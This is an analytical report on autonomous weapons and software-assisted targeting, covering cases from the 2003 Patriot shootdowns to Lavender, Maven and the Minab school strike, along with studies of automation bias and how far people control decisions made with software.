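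Of the three proposals, this one best fits the distinction between a weapon's design and its use. An inspector can check whether a profile can change, and does not need to know what a commander was thinking. The proposal works well for mines, because an object either weighs enough to trigger one or does not, but it is harder to apply to image recognition. Each civilian vehicle in the search example has a one in 500 chance of setting off an attack, and it isn't obvious whether such a vehicle "falls within" the profile. If it does, almost every profile covers civilian objects, and the rule against mixed areas forbids nearly everything on land. If it does not, the rule permits the search over two hundred square kilometres. Moyes recognised that machine learning can make it impossible to know what triggers a match, and argued that profiles must be transparent enough for a commander to understand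 their implications.

Moyes thought that fixed figures for area, duration and the number and scale of strikes were perhaps bound to be arbitrary, and preferred general principles for the time being. A commander would have to limit the area and duration of the search enough to make the legal judgements the attack requires. It is unclear whether three civilian vehicles per square kilometre would count as "mixed" with the military ones, or whether fifty square kilometres would be small enough.

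## Weapons that choose targets within limits set before launch

For decades, crews and commanders have decided where a weapon may operate, for how long and against what, and have left a sensor and software to pick the object it strikes. The evidence about how well this works is very uneven. Military investigators reconstructed the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 in detail, but the evidence for the two most important recent cases, both from Ukraine, consists of one developer's account and wreckage.

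### Air defence

A Patriot battery consists of a radar, several missile launchers and a small crew in a control cabin. The radar follows whatever flies through its sector, and software classifies each object as an aircraft or a particular kind of missile by its speed, height and path. People set the sector and the classification criteria in advance. They also choose whether an operator must order each launch or the battery fires automatically unless an operator stops it. The automatic mode is meant mainly for ballistic missiles.

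On 23 March 2003, in the first week of the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. The British board of inquiry found that the software had classed the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The criteria for that class were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, and nobody had narrowed them to the ones Iraq might have. The Tornado's identification transponder was probably not working. Some of the battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so its operators saw only part of what was happening in the airspace, and they had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

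A person ordered that launch, so it was not an autonomous attack. But the order relied on a category that someone had defined too broadly long before, and the crew could not realistically have discovered this within a minute.

Ten days later another battery shot down an American F/A-18 and killed the pilot. By then commanders had told batteries to keep their launchers on standby so that none would fire automatically. Paul Scharre recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that an officer saw what looked like an incoming ballistic missile, though there was none, and told the crew to bring the launchers to "ready". The officer wanted to prepare for a decision on whether to fire, but the battery was still in automatic mode and fired once the launchers were ready.

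The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, noted in 2005 that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties in the campaign while the Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles, or roughly 4,500 friendly flights for every real missile. If the software had misread only one flight in 10,000 as a missile, the crews would have faced about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones. An error rate that is very low in testing can therefore still be dangerous when friendly aircraft greatly outnumber missiles, just as the munition in the previous section became dangerous when it scanned enough civilian vehicles.

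In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), the political scientists Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts catalogued the automated functions of 28 air defence systems and studied several disasters, including the Patriot shootings and the USS Vincennes's destruction of an Iranian airliner in 1988. They found that automation had turned operators from active controllers into supervisors, who watch a process and are supposed to step in when it goes wrong. To do that, an operator has to understand how the system identifies targets, know what is happening outside the cabin, and have enough time to question the system's output. Bode and Watts argued that crews often lack all three, and that by fielding these systems for decades without much debate, states have made very limited human control seem normal.

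Bode and Watts's work is awkward for governments that want to leave air defence out of the rules, as Czechia did in Geneva, because air defence supplies the best evidence of how human supervision fails. But they studied disasters, so their work can't show how often a supervisor prevented one. The Vincennes is also a complicated case, because the ship's computer correctly showed the airliner climbing while members of the crew reported that it was descending. More time might have saved the passengers, but it isn't clear that more human judgement would have.

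### The Harpy and the Kargu-2

Air defences stay near the thing they protect and react to what comes towards them. A loitering munition goes out and looks.

The Israeli Harpy, which dates from the 1990s, is the closest real weapon to the invented radar hunter in earlier sections. Its users load the radar signals it should look for and the area it should patrol, and it then hunts as the invented weapon does. According to Scharre, it can fly for about two and a half hours, long enough to cover some 500 kilometres. He contrasts it with the American HARM, an anti-radar missile that flies for less than five minutes, so whoever fires it needs to have a particular radar in mind. Operators cannot recall the original Harpy, but the Harop, a later relative, has a camera and a data link that let an operator watch and abort the attack.

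People mostly agree on how the Harpy works but disagree about whether its limits are enough. The hypothetical radar hunter had a window of thirty minutes, which was already long enough to cause problems near a village, and the Harpy's window is five times as long.

In March 2021 a UN panel monitoring the arms embargo on Libya described fighting from a year earlier, in which forces allied to the government in Tripoli pursued Khalifa Haftar's retreating troops. The panel wrote that drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted these troops down, and that the autonomous weapons had been programmed to attack without a link to an operator. The Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter, became famous after several news outlets concluded that a machine had killed a person on its own for the first time, though this may never have happened.

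The panel did not say that a Kargu-2 had killed anybody, or give evidence that one had been flying in an autonomous mode when it attacked. STM, the manufacturer, replied that the drone cannot select and attack a target unless an operator presses a button. Glavcom's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*, a Ukrainian news report, also notes that nobody confirmed any deaths. The case is therefore weak evidence about how armies use such weapons, although people often cite it.

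### Drones that finish an attack without a link

Most of the "AI drones" in Ukraine steer themselves into a target the pilot has already chosen, rather than searching for one. A pilot flies a small attack drone by watching its video, and the link tends to fail near the end of the flight because of jamming or because the drone has dropped behind a hill or trees. With last-stage autonomy, the pilot marks a vehicle on the screen while the picture is still good. Software then follows that part of the image from frame to frame and steers the drone into the vehicle.

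According to 24 Kanal's *Автономний український дрон таємно знищував російських солдатів*, Major Danylo Polozhukhno of Ukraine's 21st Separate Regiment of Unmanned Systems said that his unit's drones can lock on to a target, track it and fly the last metres by themselves, but do not select targets without an operator. Russia has developed similar weapons. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) describes the Tyuvik, whose developers say it strikes on its own after an operator has determined the target.

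A person has chosen the particular object, so these drones generally fall outside the experts' description of an autonomous weapon. The pilot gives up the chance to change course in the last seconds. If the lorry turns out to be an ambulance, nobody can stop the drone. But a pilot whose link has failed can't stop an ordinary drone either, and that drone will crash wherever it is heading. The pilot therefore seems to lose little control, provided that the software keeps to the object the pilot marked.

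Control is harder to judge when the software loses the target, for example because smoke drifts across or the lorry drives under trees. If the drone then stops, the pilot's choice still governs the attack, but if it searches for another lorry, it has become a weapon that searches, and Gubrud's objection about the missile among the ships applies. Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI* reports that Ukraine said these drones used AI to find and strike their targets when they lost signal, which sounds like more than following a marked patch of an image. Still, the targets were military aircraft parked at Russian air bases, where few objects other than bombers have a bomber's shape.

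A headline may call a weapon autonomous even when a person chooses its targets. Censor.NET's *Ukrainian interceptor drones are already autonomously shooting down Shaheds* describes a system that automates 95% of an interception, from the launch of the drone to the destruction of the Shahed, a Russian long-range attack drone. An operator still does the part that matters most for human control, which is to watch the targets in real time, select one and give the command to strike.

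### The test near Bakhmut

New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (10 June 2026) reported a test that went well past this line. Its source, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center. He said at a press event hosted by a Ukrainian embassy that about two years earlier, Ukrainian forces had sent ten quadcopters towards the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in what he called "Terminator mode".

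According to the account relayed by Glavcom, the drones flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes, then switched to fully autonomous operation, set to search a predetermined stretch of the front. People chose the area, the number of drones and the mode, but after that they saw no video and could not intervene. "Everything it sees will be killed", Kokhanovskyy said, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026).

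Piloted drones surveyed the area afterwards, and Kokhanovskyy summed up what they found as "a couple of soldiers, one truck". That is the only observation in the account, and it reached the public through him. There is no footage of the attack, and nobody has said what happened to the other drones, some of which may have missed, crashed or hit the same target twice. Artillery and piloted drones also kill people on this front, so two bodies and a wrecked lorry do not by themselves establish what hit them.

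Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reported that the manufacturer had "confirmed" the killings. A longer article in the same journal, *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), was more careful, noting that the claim originates with Kokhanovskyy and that Kyiv has not confirmed it. It added that the evidence is unlikely to confirm the claim, because a weapon with no data link leaves no operator logs or video feed.

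He was admitting to something that Ukraine's rules forbid, which people rarely do for no reason, and this makes his account more believable. But he also builds autonomous drones and would like those rules changed, so he may not be impartial. A test of roughly this kind probably took place, though the number of deaths and their exact cause remain uncertain.

The rule requires a person to take part in identifying and confirming a target, and Kokhanovskyy said it was why the technology had not come into wide use. Participants at the press event said officials were discussing a looser version with defence companies.

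If the account is right, the test was limited to one area, ten drones and as much time as their batteries allowed. On area, duration and number of attacks, it might compare reasonably well with the CCW draft of December 2025. It fails on the type of target, because "everything" sets no limit. The drones could also attack a civilian, or a soldier who was wounded or had raised his hands. Some civilians were still living in Chasiv Yar in 2024, though nobody has said that the search area included any of the town. The ICRC's proposed ban on weapons that target people would rule out an attack like this however small the area.

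### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, Russian drones attacked a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia. One exploded nearby, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. Seven weeks later, the New York Times reported that the drone had been operating without a pilot. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), the evidence for this came from Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators.

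They reported finding cameras on the drones but no antennas for contact with an operator. The drone that killed the three people had flown in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. The wreckage contained Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers, which cost a few hundred dollars each. Ukrainian officials said the minicomputer in the Zaporizhzhia drone was not encrypted, so experts could examine its stored images of terrain and code that showed what kinds of objects it was meant to recognise and attack.

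Officials showed reporters the wreckage of two similar drones, and the reporters photographed the module in each. Nvidia confirmed from the photographs that both were its Jetson Orin modules, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*. The newspaper did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians.

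The investigators believe that an operator programmed the drone to fly to that petrol station, and that near the end of its flight it picked its own target there, probably the propane tanks. It apparently failed to get round a building beside the station and exploded before reaching the tanks.

The missing antennas and the radio silence are good evidence that nobody could call the drone off. They don't show that it chose anything, because a drone that navigates to fixed coordinates by comparing the ground with stored pictures needs no antenna either. The claim about choice therefore depends on what the experts read in the code. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, was accordingly cautious. ČT24's *Ruský dron řízený AI zabil tři civilisty* quotes her as saying that the use of autonomous AI in this attack "would be" the first documented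 case of its kind. International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* nonetheless reported that forensic work had confirmed the theory.

Other reports make the theory more plausible. On 1 July, five days before the attack on the petrol station, Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises Ukraine's defence minister, reported a drone of the same model, the Molniya, with a camera and a computer but no control antenna. Digi24's *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya”, utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei* reports that he took this as a sign that navigation, identification and attack would all become autonomous. Soon after announcing the find, he said that Russia was using the autonomous version on a large scale in Zaporizhzhia, according to 24 Kanal's *Росіяни почали масово застосовувати в Запоріжжі автономні дрони "Молния" з ШІ*.

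Even if the investigators are right about everything, it is not clear how much the drone's autonomy contributed to these deaths. People chose to attack the petrol station, where customers were likely to be. If the drone had reached the propane tanks, the explosion might have killed more of them. The immediate failure was that the drone hit a building, which piloted drones also do. An attack on a civilian petrol station would need a strong justification whether a person or the drone picked the aim point, and who could be held liable for this one is a separate question.

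The international lawyer León Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) takes a different view in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*. He asks who intended these deaths, given that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". But according to the investigators' reconstruction, the operators also sent the drone to a particular station. This makes the weapon hard to classify under the experts' text of September 2026. It may fall outside the text's description if the station was the specific target, because the drone then chose only where on the station to strike. It falls within the description if the tanks were the target, because the software then chose among whatever tanks it could find.

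Autonomy clearly removed the chance to notice the people. A pilot watching the video might have seen them and turned away, or flown on anyway.

### What armies gain

The first military argument for these weapons is that jamming can cut a piloted drone off from its operator. The drone needs a radio link in both directions, and both sides in Ukraine work hard to break it. Bondar estimated in a 2025 report that autonomous guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. At those rates, an army would need one or two drones for each hit instead of five to ten.

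Radio silence also protects people on the attacking side. The enemy can trace a pilot's transmissions and shell their source, whereas a unit that launches a silent drone can leave at once. Silence also hides the drone. Beskrestnov warned Ukrainians that a drone detector, which listens for radio signals, would no longer save them.

Speed is another advantage. A computer "can see the target sooner than a human can", the Ukrainian developer Yaroslav Azhnyuk says in the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*. That matters when a city faces dozens of Shaheds in one night. Automation also lets a small crew use many weapons at once. Kokhanovskyy is now building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that would need a person only at the last step.

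These reasons are serious, but they don't all support the same degree of autonomy. Most of the resistance to jamming comes from letting software guide the drone after a person has picked the target. Interceptors get most of their speed even when an operator still gives the order. Letting the weapon search for targets adds an advantage only where no person can see the target in time to choose it, for example because it is moving far behind the front or there are too many targets for the available crews. The sociologist Anthony King of the University of Exeter, whom Glavcom quotes, thinks human control remains more effective at this stage of the war even though full autonomy is technically possible.

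Armies are still testing weapons that search for their own targets. Meduza reports that, according to Ukraine, Russia has been testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026. It also reports that Ukraine's forces have been testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently, which Mykhailo Fedorov disclosed after he had left office as defence minister. The Crimean tests seem to conflict with the rule that a person must confirm each target, unless the government has made an exception.

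### What a commander knows about the area

One objection to limits set before launch is that they are only as good as someone's knowledge of what is inside them. A weapon confined to an area on a map could still hit farmers working in a field there.

That knowledge also goes out of date. In the ten minutes or so that the quadcopters near Bakhmut took to reach their area, a person walking at 5 km/h covers some 800 metres, and a car at 40 km/h covers nearly seven kilometres. So even if a scout had confirmed at launch that the area held only enemy soldiers, a car could have driven in before the search began. Over the Harpy's two and a half hours, the same car could travel 100 kilometres.

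Castellanos-Jankiewicz adds that once an enemy jams a drone, the only human control left is what people put into it before launch, and that afterwards nobody can verify what it saw. The army therefore learns little from its mistakes. Investigators could reconstruct the Patriot shootings because they could question the crews and the aircraft were on the same side. After an attack like the one near Bakhmut, an army that doesn't send another drone to look may never find out that it hit the wrong people.

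Defenders of such weapons can reply that commanders have always fired into places they could not see. An artillery barrage on a wood kills whoever is there, while a drone that recognises vehicles may spare people on foot. This is a fair point about harm, but it holds only if the drone's software is good at telling vehicles from people and the army doesn't search a much larger area because each drone seems discriminating. Whether accepting the risk in advance also makes the commander morally responsible is a separate question.

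The Molniya's limits in the table below are approximate. 24 Kanal gives its range as 30 to 60 kilometres, depending on the version, and Báo Hà Tĩnh's *Nga triển khai UAV nhựa xốp dùng AI* gives 30 kilometres and a flight time of 40 minutes.

| Case | Area | Duration | Target type | Chance to intervene | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot, Iraq, 2003 | Radar sector around the battery | Continuous watch; about a minute to decide on the Tornado | Missiles, sorted by speed, height and path | Before launch, but very briefly | Official inquiries |
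| Harpy | Set by its users; it can cover about 500 km | About 2.5 hours | Radars with a matching signal | None after launch in the original version | Published descriptions of the weapon |
| Kargu-2, Libya, 2020 | Unknown | Unknown | Convoys and retreating troops, according to the UN panel | Unknown; the maker says an operator must approve | UN panel, disputed |
| Last-stage autonomy, Ukraine | Surroundings of an object a person chose | Usually the final seconds or metres | One chosen object | Until the link fails | Soldiers and developers |
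| Test near Bakhmut, about 2024 | Size unknown; 3–5 km from launch | About 10 minutes to get there; search time unknown | "Everything" the drones found | None, according to the developer | One developer |
| Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 | One petrol station; search radius unknown | Unknown; up to about 40 minutes for this model | Probably propane tanks (inferred) | Apparently none (inferred from the missing antenna) | Wreckage and Ukrainian officials |

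## Targets proposed by software and approved by people

An army can also have software find targets and a person decide whether to strike them. A crew then attacks with an ordinary bomb or missile. This reverses the arrangement in the reported test near Bakhmut. Because a person approves each specific target, every strike has a human in the loop, and the weapon falls outside the CCW experts' description of an autonomous weapon system and most other definitions. But the approval may add very little control if the person knows only what the software shows them and has a few seconds to decide.

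### From data to a proposed target

A decision-support system for targeting proposes or ranks targets, and a person accepts or rejects them. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target*, such a system draws on data from space, air, land and sea sensors, intercepted signals, reports from human sources, and a growing amount of commercial and public data. The software links records that seem to concern the same place or person, looks for the features of a target, and lists the candidates that match well enough. Staff review the list, plan the attacks and pass the plans to a commander.

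People can check this process at several points, starting with whether the data are true and up to date, because every later step depends on them. Homeland Security News Wire reports that the US military nearly boarded a Chinese commercial ship after an AI system led analysts to believe the ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran.

Somebody also has to decide how closely a person must match before the software proposes them as a target. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a system scans a million people, of whom 30,000 are fighters. With a strict threshold, it lists 90% of the fighters and 0.3% of everyone else. That is 27,000 fighters and 2,910 civilians, so about one name in ten is wrong. With a looser threshold, it lists 95% of the fighters and 1% of everyone else. This adds 1,500 fighters and 6,790 civilians, and about one name in four is now wrong. Whoever sets the threshold affects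 far more people than an officer who reviews a single name.

After the software proposes a target, a reviewer can compare it with evidence the software didn't use, such as a new photograph. Just before the strike, someone can check that the target is still there and that no civilians have arrived. An officer who reads only the software's summary and presses "accept" has done neither, and is close to Article 36's hypothetical person who fires whenever a light comes on.

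### Lavender and Gospel

The best-known examples are two systems that Israel has used in Gaza. Most of the public detail about them comes from the journalist Yuval Abraham's reporting for the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, which also shared their material with the Guardian (Fortune, 2024).

Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) proposes buildings and other structures as targets, and can produce dozens in a day, according to Common Dreams. Lavender marks people. Abraham's report on Lavender relied on six Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war and worked with these systems. In *Israel's lethal AI*, Nover cites the Guardian's figure of 37,000 potential targets. +972 also described Where's Daddy?, a third system that, according to The Conversation, alerts the military when someone Lavender has marked returns home, often to their family. Software then supplies the time and place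 of a strike as well as the target's name.

According to Abraham's report, quoted in Longreads (2024), the army gave officers sweeping approval early in the war to adopt Lavender's lists and didn't require them to check why the system had chosen a name or to look at the raw intelligence. One source said they normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male. Officers did this although they knew the system made errors in about 10% of cases and sometimes marked people with only a loose connection to a militant group.

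If that error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it would have been listed by mistake. At 20 seconds each, one officer could check all the names in a little over 200 hours. The check would catch cases where the software had marked a woman, but not cases where it had mistaken a male civilian for a fighter.

The Israeli military disputes this account, saying the computer's output is only advisory and humans make the key targeting decisions (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2024). Sumability's *Questions Raised Over Israel's Use of AI in Gaza Bombing Campaign*, a summary of a CNN report, says the military also denied using AI to identify terrorists and said it reviews targets carefully before strikes. According to Nover, the military did not deny that Lavender exists.

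Part of the denial is compatible with what the officers said. An officer who approves a name after 20 seconds has made the final decision, and the software's output was formally only advice. The dispute is about how carefully people reviewed that advice. The accounts of six insiders are substantial evidence that something was wrong, but the 20-second figure comes from one anonymous person's description of their own habits. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026) cite later reporting by the Washington Post and think the early reports of seconds-long reviews were probably incorrect. They think the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that Israeli commanders had accepted under their rules of engagement.

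If they are right, the reviewers were less careless than the early reports suggested, and more of the responsibility falls on whoever chose the threshold. Ekelhof sees control as spread over the whole targeting process, and on that view a short final check could be acceptable if somebody had examined the evidence earlier. But if Abraham's sources are right that nobody had to look at the raw intelligence, many of these names may not have been examined before that check.

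### Maven and the school in Minab

The main American system is Palantir's Maven Smart System. It combines more than 150 kinds of input into one picture, which commanders use for targeting and directing operations. Kahn and colleagues report that twenty people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to match a targeting cell that had needed more than two thousand in the 2003 Iraq war. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) reports that the Pentagon made Maven a "program of record" in March 2026, which gives it long-term status.

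By then Maven was in use against Iran. According to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), the United States and Israel attacked on 28 February 2026 and struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours with Maven's help, and the count reached 13,000 within a month.

On that first day, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reported that weapons analysts identified the fragments as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not have. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. In commercial satellite images, walls and separate entrances appear to divide the school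 from the base by 2017, and a 2018 image shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch.

These facts are well supported. The explanation of how the school became a target is less certain, because it comes from unnamed officials who took part in the Pentagon's internal investigation and spoke to Bloomberg. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, according to *How Did AI Fail Trump in His War Against Iran?* (2026), a summary of O'Connor's article by the Iranian outlet AhlulBayt News Agency.

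The officials described small failures that added up. The military's main intelligence database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. One analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to that database. The old classification went into Maven with other potential targets, and Maven's output listed the site as a recommended target for the first day. The government wanted an overwhelming opening attack, which shortened the time for finalising targets. Maven helped staff do in minutes much of the target-list preparation that had taken hours in earlier wars.

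The site then went through the usual review, which traditionally involves intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers, commanders and launch crews, so several people had a chance to catch the mistake. But some staff at Central Command, which carried out the attack, expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, and the officials said these staff relied on it too heavily. A team that specialises in preventing civilian harm might have noticed the school, but nobody from such a team reviewed the site before the strike. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of the Pentagon's units for this work, which left Central Command's team with one person instead of ten.

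According to the Los Angeles Times, Palantir denies that it was responsible for the data in Maven or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and says there is no evidence that its software caused the mistake. A person familiar with the matter said the company later added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target, and that it has already caught some anomalies. This suggests that the check people expected was technically possible, though it doesn't prove the earlier version was defective.

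Maven's use in the war is much better documented than any role for Anthropic's AI model, Claude. Iran's envoy told the UN Security Council in November that the United States had used both systems on 28 February to identify and prioritise targets, as Tehran Times' *The Silicon Valley kill chain* (2026) reported. Iran is a party to the war, and its envoy cited published reports rather than Iran's own evidence.

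A UN fact-finding mission concluded in September that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target. It found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, specifically an indiscriminate attack, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The White House dismissed the report and said only Iran had committed war crimes, according to Zee News. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility for the strike.

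If the officials' account is right, people made the original mistake and software quickly passed it on. The case also seems to fail Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition, which requires one person who both understands the system and accepts responsibility for it. The staff believed that Maven would detect outdated intelligence, but its maker says that was never its function. Perhaps none of the many people who approved the target knew that nobody was checking how old the intelligence was.

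### How often people follow bad advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. It can lead people to act on wrong advice, or to do nothing because the machine raised no alarm. Psychologists have studied it for decades, mostly outside the armed forces.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested for automation bias among 9,000 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia. The Chinese and Russian samples covered only urban adults. Participants judged from a picture whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an adversary's, using the shape of its wings, wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which parts of the aircraft were hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to answer.

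In most rounds, participants gave an answer, then received advice and could change their mind. The experimenters randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, and whether the advice was right. In one condition, participants received no advice.

People changed their answers more often when the adviser was described as well tested. Those with the least background in AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, those with a little knowledge trusted it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew more. This is worrying for an army that gives its officers a one-day course, which may teach them just enough to trust the AI too much.

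Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured automation bias only in the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the answer. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of these rounds, and the comparison group did so in 9.0%. These rates understate the problem because they include rounds in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the rates were 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the comparison group, after adjusting for differences such as age and background in AI.

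So training may help, although the experiment can't separate its effect from that of West Point's admissions process. The cadets also sensibly gave more weight to a well-tested adviser, changing their answers nearly twice as often as they did for one still being tested. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made no significant difference, which suggests that part of what people call automation bias is a more general willingness to defer to advice.

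Kahn and colleagues also reported that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, but this is weak evidence of distrust. The number of rounds they counted roughly equals the total number of easy rounds with AI advice, so the figure seems to include rounds in which people's first answer already agreed with the AI and they had no reason to change it.

These results may not fully apply to a targeting cell. The participants answered before they saw the advice, had their own picture to look at, and knew that the adviser could be wrong. According to Abraham's sources, a Lavender reviewer started from the machine's answer and didn't have to look at the evidence behind it. The cadets' 8.3% may be optimistic for reviewers in that position. The experiment also tested only whether people act on bad advice, so it could not measure the kind of mistake the officials described at Minab,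 where staff took the absence of a warning as reassurance. Nor did it test how people respond to software that has been right for weeks. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people make more of these errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies.

### A person's share of the decision

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, tried to measure how much a person contributes to a decision made with software. They used entropy, which measures how uncertain an outcome is. If a decision X has several possible values x, and p(x) is the probability of each, its entropy in bits is

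H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A decision that always goes the same way has an entropy of 0. A decision that goes each of two ways half the time has an entropy of 1. Where software classifies an object and a person has the final say, the person's share is

share = H(X|Y) / H(X) = [H(X,Y) − H(Y)] / H(X)

- X is the person's decision to strike or not.
- Y is the software's classification of the object as a target or not.
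- H(X) and H(Y) are the entropies of X and Y.
- H(X,Y) is the entropy of the two together.
- H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about the person's decision that remains once we know the classification.

The two versions are equal because the uncertainty about the pair is the uncertainty about Y plus the uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. (A later paper by Douer and Meyer misprints the numerator as H(X,Y) − H(X).) The share is 0 if the person always follows the software, because knowing its output then leaves no uncertainty about the decision, and 1 if the person's decisions have no connection with the output.

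Suppose that the software recommends a strike half the time and that the person departs from its advice at random in 5% of cases, equally often in each direction. The person then also strikes half the time, so H(X) is 1. The remaining uncertainty is

H(X|Y) = −0.05 log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 log₂ 0.95 ≈ 0.29

so the share is about 0.29. If the person departs from the advice in only 1% of cases, it falls to about 0.08.

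The share also depends on what the person is allowed to do. If the software marks 2% of the people it scans, and the reviewer rejects 5% of those names but can't add any, the share is only about 0.04, because the software alone has ruled out the other 98%. This example is closer to what a reviewer of a target list does.

The measure counts random errors as influence. The person in the first example might have departed from the advice because of tiredness or a slip of the hand, but an analyst who overruled the software in the same 5% of cases, each time correctly, would also get 0.29. An officer who ignored the software and tossed a coin would get 1, the maximum, while one who investigated every file for a day and found the software right each time would get 0. A low share is therefore a reason to ask whether the reviewer is doing anything, but a high share doesn't show good judgement. For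 that we would need to know whether the reviewer overrules the software in response to the facts, which is roughly what Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition requires of the whole system.

Douer and Meyer applied the model to a weapon that detects and classifies objects and has a human operator. They assumed that the operator is rational, knows how good the software is, wants the same outcomes, and has some information of their own. The person's share drops below 20% if the software is more than twice as good as the person at telling targets from other objects, and is close to zero if it is more than three times as good. Because the model leaves out time, it gives the same result whether the operator has to approve each attack or can only stop it. In practice time matters a lot, since an operator who is too slow prevents the attack if approval is required but permits it if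 they can only stop it.

Douer and Meyer then tested the predictions on sixty students at Tel Aviv University in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019). The students played quality inspectors who had to reject defective items. A rectangle on the screen tended to be longer for a defective item, and a red or green square showed how the software had classified the item. For half the students, the experimenters made the task harder by making the two kinds of rectangle more alike. Every student worked with two systems, one that classified 87% of items correctly and one that classified 69% correctly.

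| Student's own ability | Software | Share predicted for an ideal user | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Weaker | 69% | 77% |
| Low | Good | 12% | 46% |
| High | Weaker | 87% | 85% |
| High | Good | 47% | 60% |

The model predicted most of the shares fairly well, but failed for students with low ability who used the good system. They should almost always have followed the software, but they kept relying on their own judgement. A second experiment with 30 students gave nearly the same result, 43%. The students would have scored better by ignoring the rectangle and copying the coloured square.

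That is nearly the opposite of automation bias, and it makes it harder to measure meaningful human control by how often people overrule the machine. But it depends on the software being better, which the students could discover because they saw after every item whether they had been right. A reviewer of bombing targets may never get that feedback. The students could also spend up to 30 seconds looking at a rectangle, longer than the Lavender source reported spending on a person.

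More encouragingly, when the software in the second experiment was set to raise many more false alarms, the students took a share of 85%, close to the model's prediction of 73%. So people can notice that a machine has been set to priorities different from their own and rely on it less, at least when they get prompt feedback. For a strike that has already happened, *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) develops further measures of a person's part in a single event. An investigator would still need to know how reliable the system was and what the reviewer had been able to see.

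### What a reviewer would need

The most obvious requirement is time. If a proper check of a target takes half an hour, 1,000 targets require 500 hours of work. Twenty-five people could do that in two and a half eight-hour days. One person, all that remained of Central Command's civilian-harm team, would need more than twelve working weeks. An army that uses software to produce targets faster has to add reviewers at the same rate or accept shorter reviews, but part of the software's appeal is that it needs fewer staff.

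More time achieves little, though, if the reviewer sees only the data the software used. The database listed the Minab site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, so ten more minutes with that entry would not have exposed the error, whereas a recent satellite image might have revealed the school in seconds. If one proposed target in ten is wrong, a reviewer with separate evidence who catches nine in ten of these errors reduces the rate to about 1%, but a reviewer who reads the same faulty record will miss most of them. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review which found that the best designs push people to verify the output independently and that poor explanations can increase misplaced trust, so having the software explain its output is no substitute for a second source.

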